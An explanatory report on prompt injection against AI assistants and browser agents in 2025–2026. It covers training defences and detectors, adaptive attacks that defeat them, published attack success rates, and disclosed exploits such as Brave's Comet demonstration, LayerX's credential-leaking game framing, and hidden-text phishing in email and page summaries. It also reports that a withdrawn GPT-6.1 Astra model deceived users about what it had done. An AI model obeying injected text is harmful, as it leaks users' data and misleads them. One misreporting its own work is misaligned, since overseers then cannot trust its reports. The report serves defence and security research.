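Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model on prompt injections. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input. The separate inputs that OpenAI offered in 2022 had not stopped injections, and StruQ adds training meant to make the model respect the separation. The researchers plant an instruction in the data and train the model to answer as it should if the planted instruction were absent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as maximising the probability of the clean answer when the input is contaminated.

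SecAlign trains a model on two answers to each input that contains an injected instruction. One answer does what the user asked, and the other obeys the injected instruction. Training makes the model prefer the first, so it learns from an example of the mistake as well as from the correct response.

The attacks used in training can be written by people or generated by software. He and colleagues report that StruQ, SecAlign and SecAlign's later version, Meta SecAlign, used hand-designed templates or attacks. Google used an automated system to generate effective injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this "model hardening" and reports that it lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks.

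### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that checks text for injections, like the classifier that EchoLeak evaded. Most detectors that researchers have tested are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. If the detector flags text, the assistant's software can remove it or stop the request. Developers can add a detector without changing the main model, but one that is too sensitive will also block harmless messages, because ordinary work email is full of instructions, such as a request to send a file by Friday.

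Some detectors test how outside text affects a model. DataSentinel gives a model a small secret task together with the outside text. If the model fails the task, the detector flags the text as having diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure the model's internal activity at several layers and flag a text only if enough layers show signs of an instruction. They report false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless tasks. Their calculation of how this voting reduces false alarms assumes that the layers make mistakes roughly independently, which is uncertain because each layer builds on the one before. They ran existing attacks with standard settings, so those results don't show how the detector would perform against an attack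 designed to defeat it.

### How Google combines the layers

Google uses several of these methods together in Workspace, its set of office products that includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how the company updates them. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, its bug bounty programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and check whether it is already in their catalogue, then use AI to generate variants of it. They use the results to improve four kinds of defence:

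- Fixed rules require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and limit how the assistant combines tools. Google can change these rules quickly through a central system, without retraining a model.
- Machine-learning classifiers look for injections. Google trains them on some of the variants and keeps others back for testing.
- Defences that use a language model receive revised instructions.
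- Gemini itself gets further training to ignore harmful instructions in the data it reads.

In 2025 Google had also listed security reminders for the model and notices that tell users about a blocked threat.

Google simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and off to see how much a change helps, which is a sensible way to measure one layer's contribution. However, Gavish gives no attack success rates. The test attacks are also variants of ones Google already knows about, so a good result is stronger evidence about variations on old attacks than about new ones.

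### How AgentDojo scores an agent

In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a public test that checks separately whether an agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused every task would be safe from prompt injection but useless. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four groups, and its attacks are in the content that the agent reads while working on them.

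He and colleagues use three measures with this test. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

If an agent completes the user's task in 60 of 100 attacked runs and the attacker's task in 5, its utility under attack is 60% and its attack success rate is 5%. The agent can complete both tasks in the same run, for example by writing the summary its user requested and also sending a file to the attacker. It can also complete neither. An agent that stops whenever a message looks suspicious could have an attack success rate of 0% and still be useless to a user who needs the message dealt with.

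### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, and many researchers had tested their defences only against sets like it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading such results can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They used automated methods that improved an attack over many attempts, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

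Two of the 12 defences targeted jailbreaks. The others covered the main ways of defending against prompt injection by changing the prompt, training the model or adding a detector. For most of the 12, the original researchers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of them. For these four, the difference was especially clear:

| Defence | Earlier or standard test | Adaptive attack |
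|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |

The attack on StruQ also succeeded in every case. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Against MELON, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with information about how it worked, so keeping the design secret would have given only limited protection.

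In a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares many people's combined efforts with one automated method, so it doesn't mean that each person could defeat every defence. But a popular assistant also faces many attackers, and only one of them needs to succeed.

These attackers had some advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed them a lot of computing power, and the automated attacker could see the confidence of a detector's decision. Someone who sends an email to a stranger's assistant may receive no feedback. But an attacker can often practise on their own account with the same product.

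The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one under the conditions its designers had chosen. They considered detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but objected to treating a low attack success rate on a fixed test as evidence of security. They argued that even surviving a strong adaptive test doesn't prove a defence is secure.

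### What the models learn from defensive training

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that StruQ and SecAlign can teach a model to react to superficial features of an attack. The researchers gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 with StruQ training refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without that training, the model refused only 4% of the questions placed second. This is probably because attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model learned to treat whatever comes last as suspect.

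Single words could have a similar effect. Adding a word common in attacks to a harmless prompt increased refusals by up to 50%, while comparable technical words did not. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the defensive training data. These mistakes affect users even when nobody is attacking them. They may also help explain the results of Nasr and colleagues, since a model that relies on familiar signs of an attack can miss an attack that lacks them.

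Some attacks use false claims that don't look like instructions. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested agents with false claims that could change the outcome of a task. For example, a buyer in a dispute might cite a refund policy that doesn't exist. The agent still resolves the dispute, as its user asked, but pays the buyer too much.

They built 90 such cases and tested five models. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, attacks that directly stated the desired outcome succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for attacks that misrepresented the meaning of a record and 12.1% for false claims about the current facts. The defence searched for commands, and a false claim can look like ordinary evidence. Training a model to separate instructions from data would not necessarily help, because the false claim is itself data.

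### When more training attacks did not help

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether collecting more attacks improves the training. They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

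The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three kinds of attack not used in training. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker, PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result. In the worst case, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

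They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a training method in which the model copies correct answers. Each test used 40 tasks, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of hijacked tasks:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct answers | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
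| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct answers | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was large. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those results show little about the effect of adding more. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The study shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but not that extra attacks generally make an agent worse or that these agents were easier to hijack than untrained ones.

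He and colleagues think the attack tools kept finding the same few weaknesses and varying the wording. Training on thousands of such attacks could fix those weaknesses and leave others open. They therefore built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack. Agents trained with it still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attackers allowed around 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks succeeded on at most 10% of them, across the three models tested this way. The result is promising, but it comes from the designers' own tests on small models.

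The study also shows why an attack success rate is incomplete without a measure of usefulness. Training Llama to copy correct answers led to fewer hijacked tasks than reinforcement learning did, but the share of ordinary tasks Llama completed fell from about 40% to 16%.

### The rates developers publish

Developers now commonly report prompt injection tests when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section on the subject, as does Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews. The published rates come from very different tests:

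| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Email, automated adaptive attack | 99.8% and 53.6% |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Browser, without and with safeguards | 23.6% and 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
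| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, by the 200th attempt, without and with safeguards | 78.6% and 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Indirect injection, three versions of the model | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

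Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the attacker doesn't know what the user and the assistant have discussed, so to succeed in Google's test, the same injection has to extract private information from many different conversations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is Google DeepMind's technical report on this work, and SecurityWeek gives the figures for the email test. The attack repeatedly revised the injected text and kept the most promising versions, so 53.6% is not the chance that any one hostile email would work.

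Anthropic's pilot figures came from attacks on a browser extension. When Anthropic released a later version, it tested the new and original configurations against the same automated attacker, which tries and combines techniques known to work. This is fairer than comparing a new result with an old published figure, since the attacks may have changed as well as the product.

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen.

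Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest agent-safety gains were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with that result. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, so their success rate may be higher than this limit. On a more general test from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

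OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In its direct tests, the user is the attacker and tries to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a person whose agent reads a hostile email. It is an average over attempts in OpenAI's test environments and doesn't estimate how often customers suffer an attack.

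*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's later result as a robustness score, which implies that 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. That is lower than the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two rates are comparable only if OpenAI used the same attacks and environments.

The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol therefore do not show that Opus 5 is safer. The Opus 5 figure allows 15 attempts, and the GPT-6 Sol figure is an average from OpenAI's own tests. The tests also differ in the attacks, the tools available to the agent and what counts as a success, and only some include the safeguards around the model. The rates are most useful for comparing models or safeguards within one test.

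### From one attempt to a hundred

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 63%, which supports Willison's 2022 argument that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough.

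Real attempts are not independent. They target the same model with the same safeguards, so a text that fails once will often fail again. Some tasks are also easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest. Its average success rate would be 1%, but repeating it 100 times in a randomly chosen situation would still have only a 1% chance of success.

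For Opus 4.6, the simple calculation, which treats attempts as independent, greatly overestimated how quickly repeated attacks would succeed. In Anthropic's test of computer use without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight attempts. In the test, it was 78.6% after 200. Many attempts evidently repeated earlier failures or met situations in which the model was much harder to deceive.

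Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because someone who learns from each failure may do better on the next attempt. The automated attacks of Nasr and colleagues worked this way. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can send it to many users of the same assistant. The developer may notice the repeated attempts and block them, but a test that counts only successful injections doesn't measure how quickly that would happen.

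## Browsers and agents that act for the user, 2025 to 2026

The harm a prompt injection does depends on what the assistant can access. A browser agent reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms in a browser where its user may already be logged in to a bank, an email account and an employer's systems. Several companies released browser agents in 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Meta were offering personal agents that keep working when the user is away.

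### How an agent crosses between websites

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading what another site shows the user. For example, a page on Reddit can't read the mail in a Gmail tab, even if the user is logged in to both. A site can make exceptions for other sites it chooses through cross-origin resource sharing.

These rules restrict the code in web pages, but not an agent that uses the browser as a person would. The agent can read Reddit, then open Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and see the inbox. If a stranger's text on Reddit has misled the agent, the agent can carry information from one site to the other without breaking any rule the browser enforces. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 post for the browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib call the traditional protections "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

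A browser agent also meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It has access to private data on sites where the user is logged in, and almost any page it reads may contain text written by a stranger. An agent that can post a comment or fill in a form can also send data out, and limits on image addresses like those in ChatGPT and Bing Chat don't prevent this.

### Brave's report on Comet

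While developing its own browser agent in 2025, Brave examined competing products, including Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, it passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request.

Brave demonstrated the danger with a hostile comment on Reddit. The user asked Comet only to summarize the page, but Comet also found the email address on the user's Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. The code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the inbox, but Comet could read it too, so anyone who saw the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account.

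Reddit lets anyone comment, so the attacker didn't need to own or break into a website. The attack required nothing more from the user after they clicked the button for a summary.

Brave's timeline covers less than four weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
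| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is patched |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |

After publishing, Brave tested Comet again and added an update saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. It also reported the problem a second time. The timeline includes Perplexity's first acknowledgement but no response to the later claim, so the only source on the state of the fix is a competitor. Brave's changing verdict is still believable, because blocking one demonstration is much easier than stopping every text that could mislead the model, and repeating the original attack doesn't show which of these a fix has achieved.

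Chaikin and Sahib recommended four changes. Browsers should separate the user's request from page content, and should check independently that each action the model proposes fits the request. They should ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. They should also keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing, since an assistant summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't need to open the user's mail. This separation is the most useful of the four if the model has already been fooled, because the browser can't leak the contents of an inbox it has no access to.

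Two months later, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another injection flaw in Comet, which worked through screenshots, and one in Fellou, a smaller AI browser. Brave had told Fellou on 20 August and Perplexity on 1 October, and published both findings on 21 October. Its timeline mentions no fix for either. Willison wrote that he couldn't tell from the post whether the companies had fixed the flaws, and that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole".

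### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that same week. In agent mode, ChatGPT can view pages, click and type inside the user's browser.

People began attacking Atlas almost immediately after its release. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that several social media users had shared successful prompt injections, including one that tampered with the user's clipboard. These were demonstrations with no known victims.

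OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. He also described an optional logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which was meant to keep users aware of what the agent did on sensitive sites. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. He didn't list them there, but logged-out mode closely matches Brave's advice to separate agent browsing from the user's normal sessions.

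Logged-out mode is a strong protection because it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. But it also makes a browser agent much less useful, since an agent without access to accounts can compare flight prices but can't answer the user's mail.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update to Atlas after its own testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company found it.

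OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent, so the model learned from its successes and failures. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model uses this record to revise its attempt, and can repeat the process several times before settling on a final attack.

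The method suits browser agents because the most harmful attacks on them are long. Sending money from a bank account takes many steps, and an attacker finds out only at the end whether the attack worked. OpenAI reports that its attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described. The model also discovered the email attack that made Atlas resign on its user's behalf.

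OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards around the model. If criminals start using a new technique, OpenAI can use the same process to respond to it.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's private reasoning and they can't. But it published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so its post doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. Later results from He and colleagues suggest that training against an automated attacker can leave some weaknesses unfixed.

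In its post about the update, OpenAI said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company expects to reduce the risk over time by finding attacks earlier and making them harder to carry out. The next day, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts saw the risks as "a feature not a bug". On that view, the agent is dangerous for the same reason it is useful, because it acts on what it reads.

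The company also advised users to use logged-out mode when a task doesn't require an account, check confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow tasks. Hostile text can more easily influence an agent asked to review all emails and do whatever is needed than one asked to find a single invoice.

### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and extensions, and all six leaked a user's login credentials. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the method, which LayerX named BioShocking after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality. A web page drew the agent into a game in which the normal rules didn't seem to apply. The agent then copied credentials from the user's work account on GitHub as if this were part of the game. None of the six flagged the theft as a violation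 of its rules.

The file in the test was a harmless one that LayerX had placed there. The company warned that a real attacker could target any site the user was logged in to. According to LayerX, agents assume their surroundings are real, and their safety limits weaken once a page convinces them otherwise. The test shows that the technique worked on these products, but not how often it succeeds or whether other kinds of fiction would work as well.

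The developers responded very differently, according to LayerX:

| Product | Developer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI accepted the report | Fixed |
| Claude's browser extension | Anthropic attempted a fix | LayerX said the patch failed |
| Comet | Perplexity closed the report | No action |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | No response | No known fix |

All of this is LayerX's account, and Mascellino had asked the companies for comment when the article appeared. Perplexity may have closed the report because it disagreed about the severity or thought the attack fell outside its rules, but LayerX's account doesn't establish which. The three smaller companies' failure to respond is harder to excuse. People who choose a lesser-known AI browser may get a similar agent without a security team that responds to vulnerability reports.

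Atlas failed this test six months after OpenAI's hardening update. The update may still have been useful, since OpenAI had never claimed to have covered every attack, and it was the only one of the six developers whose fix LayerX accepted.

LayerX wanted agents to ask the user before reading from a logged-in account, and to warn the user when a page tells the agent that the usual rules no longer apply. It also wanted users to be able to limit which sites an agent can access. Only the warning requires the agent to detect something odd about the page.

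### Another extension at the controls of Claude

In July 2026, Manifold Security published a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the extension never checked whether a real person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, even if the model misread nothing.

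The victim must first have installed the hostile extension, which is plausible given that extensions with millions of users had copied people's AI conversations the year before. Browsers limit each extension to the permissions its user has granted, but an extension with far fewer permissions than Claude for Chrome could use Claude for Chrome's access. David C's description of a model as a "confusable deputy" also fits this case, although the deputy here was ordinary software around the model.

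Manifold rated the flaw high severity under the default settings, and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude read the data silently. It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Unlike prompt injection, it can be fixed completely, because a program can check whether a click came from the user.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots for paying customers on 29 September 2026. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. On 2 December the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also says that Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

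Meta's Muse is free. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology newsletter Platformer, says Meta plans to fund it by taking a share of transactions. This gives Meta a commercial reason to make buying quick, which may conflict with asking users to check each purchase. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promoted Muse heavily in September and presented it as a peer of Instagram and WhatsApp.

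These agents routinely handle other people's messages. Platformer's Casey Newton let his Dot turn down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answer questions from a bookkeeper. Tasks like these require the agent to read and respond to strangers' requests. An agent told to ignore every instruction in an email couldn't do them, so it has to judge which requests its user would want it to grant.

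For Dots, OpenAI announced a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set for themselves and a separate check before the agent acts. OpenAI's help pages, as Xcelcor summarised them in December, divide the decisions between the Dot and its user:

| Action | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Open a new website | Approves it, if the setting is "Always ask" |
| Sign in with a saved login | Approves it once, until the session expires |
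| Pay or make a booking | Approves it when the Dot asks |
| Transfer money or change a password | Takes over and does it in person |

OpenAI says that its model never sees passwords supplied by the password manager 1Password. A hostile web page therefore can't persuade the model to reveal them. But the Dot stays signed in, so someone who can steer it may not need the password. The thieves who copied Claude sessions in August didn't need one either. Users can end the session by clearing the Dot's cookies.

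The Dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and doesn't inherit every login in the user's everyday browser, which comes close to the separation that Brave recommended. This protection weakens as users approve more sites and connect more apps.

Memory is a weaker point. After the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory, Rehberger advised people to review their stored memories and delete anything suspicious. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, but Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view or delete individual Dot memories. Turning the memory setting off stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the Dot already has. If an attacker planted a false memory in a Dot, its user would have no direct way to find it.

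Meta designed the system around Muse on Sheasha's assumption that some attacks will reach the agent.

The most serious disclosure around the launch of Dots came the day before, when OpenAI said it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. No attacker was involved, but such deception matters for security because people who delegate work often have only the agent's own report to go on. Since December, Dots have had an Activity view that shows each step of a task, which users can compare with that report.

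### What approval prompts can stop

Brave, LayerX and OpenAI all want agents to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. Asking can stop an attack even after an injection has fooled the model. If the agent showed each email before sending it, a user who had asked for an out-of-office reply would surely notice a resignation letter addressed to the chief executive. Manifold rated the same flaw critical when the user had turned off confirmation and lower when they hadn't, which gives a rough idea of how much asking helps.

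Asking the user to approve an action protects them less well when the action looks like part of the task. OpenAI observed in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering. A user who has asked an agent to pay a supplier expects a request to approve the payment, and the account number may be the only thing wrong with it. To catch the error, they would have to check the number against something other than the agent's summary.

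The timing of approval also matters. A Dot's user approves a login before the Dot has read anything on the site, so there is nothing suspicious to notice yet, and hostile text may appear hours later in the same session. A prompt that appears only before sending or buying doesn't restrict what the agent reads, so LayerX asked for confirmation at the reading stage.

Companies can also weaken the human approval safeguard in their settings. OpenAI's workspace agents, which businesses build for their staff, require human approval by default before they change anything, but an agent's author can alter this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. The colleague whose mail the agent handles may have had no say in that decision.

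### Evidence that people stop reading

Anthropic's approval figures for Claude Code showed signs of inattention, and OpenAI noticed similar signs among its own staff who used Codex, its programming agent. Claw Times reports that some employees approved actions they didn't understand because they were tired of being asked. Others wrote rules that allowed whole categories of commands, or gave the agent full access, which removed its restrictions. Both are worse than carelessly approving a single action, because they also cancel later prompts.

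OpenAI responded on 30 April 2026 by releasing a feature for Codex that has a second agent review most requests. According to OpenAI, the reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Claw Times reports roughly 200 times fewer interruptions than in the default mode. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but hostile text that misled the first agent might also mislead the second. The drop in interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

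This evidence is about programmers and comes from companies describing their own products. Programmers may see dozens of routine requests in a day, whereas someone booking a holiday might get one prompt about a payment and read it closely. But programmers are also better placed than most people to understand what they are approving. Neither company's figures measure how often users approve harmful requests, which anyone relying on these prompts would need to know. Researchers could measure this by planting a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse them.

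Dots may soon provide an answer at a much larger scale. Xcelcor recommends leaving website access on "Always ask", and OpenAI advises against "Always allow". But OpenAI advertises tasks such as watching for apartments across many websites, and under "Always ask" the user gets another prompt for each new site. People who don't want to depend on these prompts can turn on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI says disables or limits Agent Mode, but they lose much of the agent's usefulness.

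## Assistants' answers used to mislead their readers, 2025 to 2026

Some attacks only have to make the reader believe a false answer from the assistant, such as the summary in Barracuda's invoice example. Approval prompts and Lockdown Mode limit what an agent can do, but not what a person does after reading such an answer.

The Guardian's *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* reports that hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT assess a product positively even though the page also contained negative reviews. The test took place when OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's search feature to paying customers.

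### A false security warning in an email summary

In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw that a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme. An attacker could hide text in an email so that the recipient saw only blank space. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini read the hidden text and added a false warning to its summary. In the demonstration, the warning claimed that the recipient's Gmail password was no longer safe and gave a phone number to call.

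The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to flag. The warning also appeared in a plausible place, because Google makes both Gmail and Gemini, and a real alert about a Gmail password would come from Google too.

0DIN rated the risk as moderate. An attacker could send the email to huge numbers of people, but each victim would have to ask for a summary and then act on it. Figueroa noted that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that Google had published countermeasures, yet the technique still worked.

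According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a test. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and to block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped the demonstration, which relied on a phone number.

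Figueroa wanted developers to remove invisible text before the model reads the email. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it leaves in visible text that is easy to overlook, such as a paragraph at the bottom of a long newsletter. Figueroa also suggested scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. That would catch more attacks, but it would also flag the summary of a genuine notice from the user's bank.

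Microsoft Copilot had the same problem as Gemini. In March 2026, Permiso showed that an attacker's email could influence Copilot's summary of it, The Hacker News reports.

### Phishing links in ChatGPT's page summaries

Permiso then tried the same idea on web pages in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. The user opened a GitHub project page and used a Firefox menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote an accurate summary, followed by a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link. The link looked like part of ChatGPT's answer, and nothing showed that it came from the page. Permiso got the same result with a page on its own website, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. It also said that Firefox was not at fault.

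In another version, the summary displayed a QR code. This is harder to defend against because the user scans the code with a phone, which bypasses the desktop browser's warnings and blocklists. A third version loaded an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the reader's IP address and browser type, and the time of the summary.

Even if OpenAI's Safe Url check worked perfectly, it could let the phishing link through, because a link that is identical for every reader carries no private data.

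Permiso's record of its exchange with OpenAI is short:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Permiso reports the flaw through OpenAI's disclosure programme |
| 30 April | OpenAI says the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce it |
| 1 May | Permiso sends a fuller report, which OpenAI first marks "Not Applicable" and later a duplicate |
| 7 May | Permiso follows up about the wider impact |
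| 29 May | Permiso publishes |

The duplicate label suggests that someone else had already reported the problem to OpenAI. Two days after publication, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from this timeline that OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it. Permiso described its own tests and reported no victims.

A similar flaw in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, undermined the approval prompt. Instructions hidden in an article shaped the AI summary, which then persuaded the user to approve an authorisation request. The developers have since patched the flaw.

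### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have used a related method to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, using the same feature as Varonis' Reprompt attack. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

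Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, whose makers promised to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

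These figures count only attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether it changed any recommendations. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. The count also leaves out promotional instructions placed directly in web pages, which don't need a link in an email.

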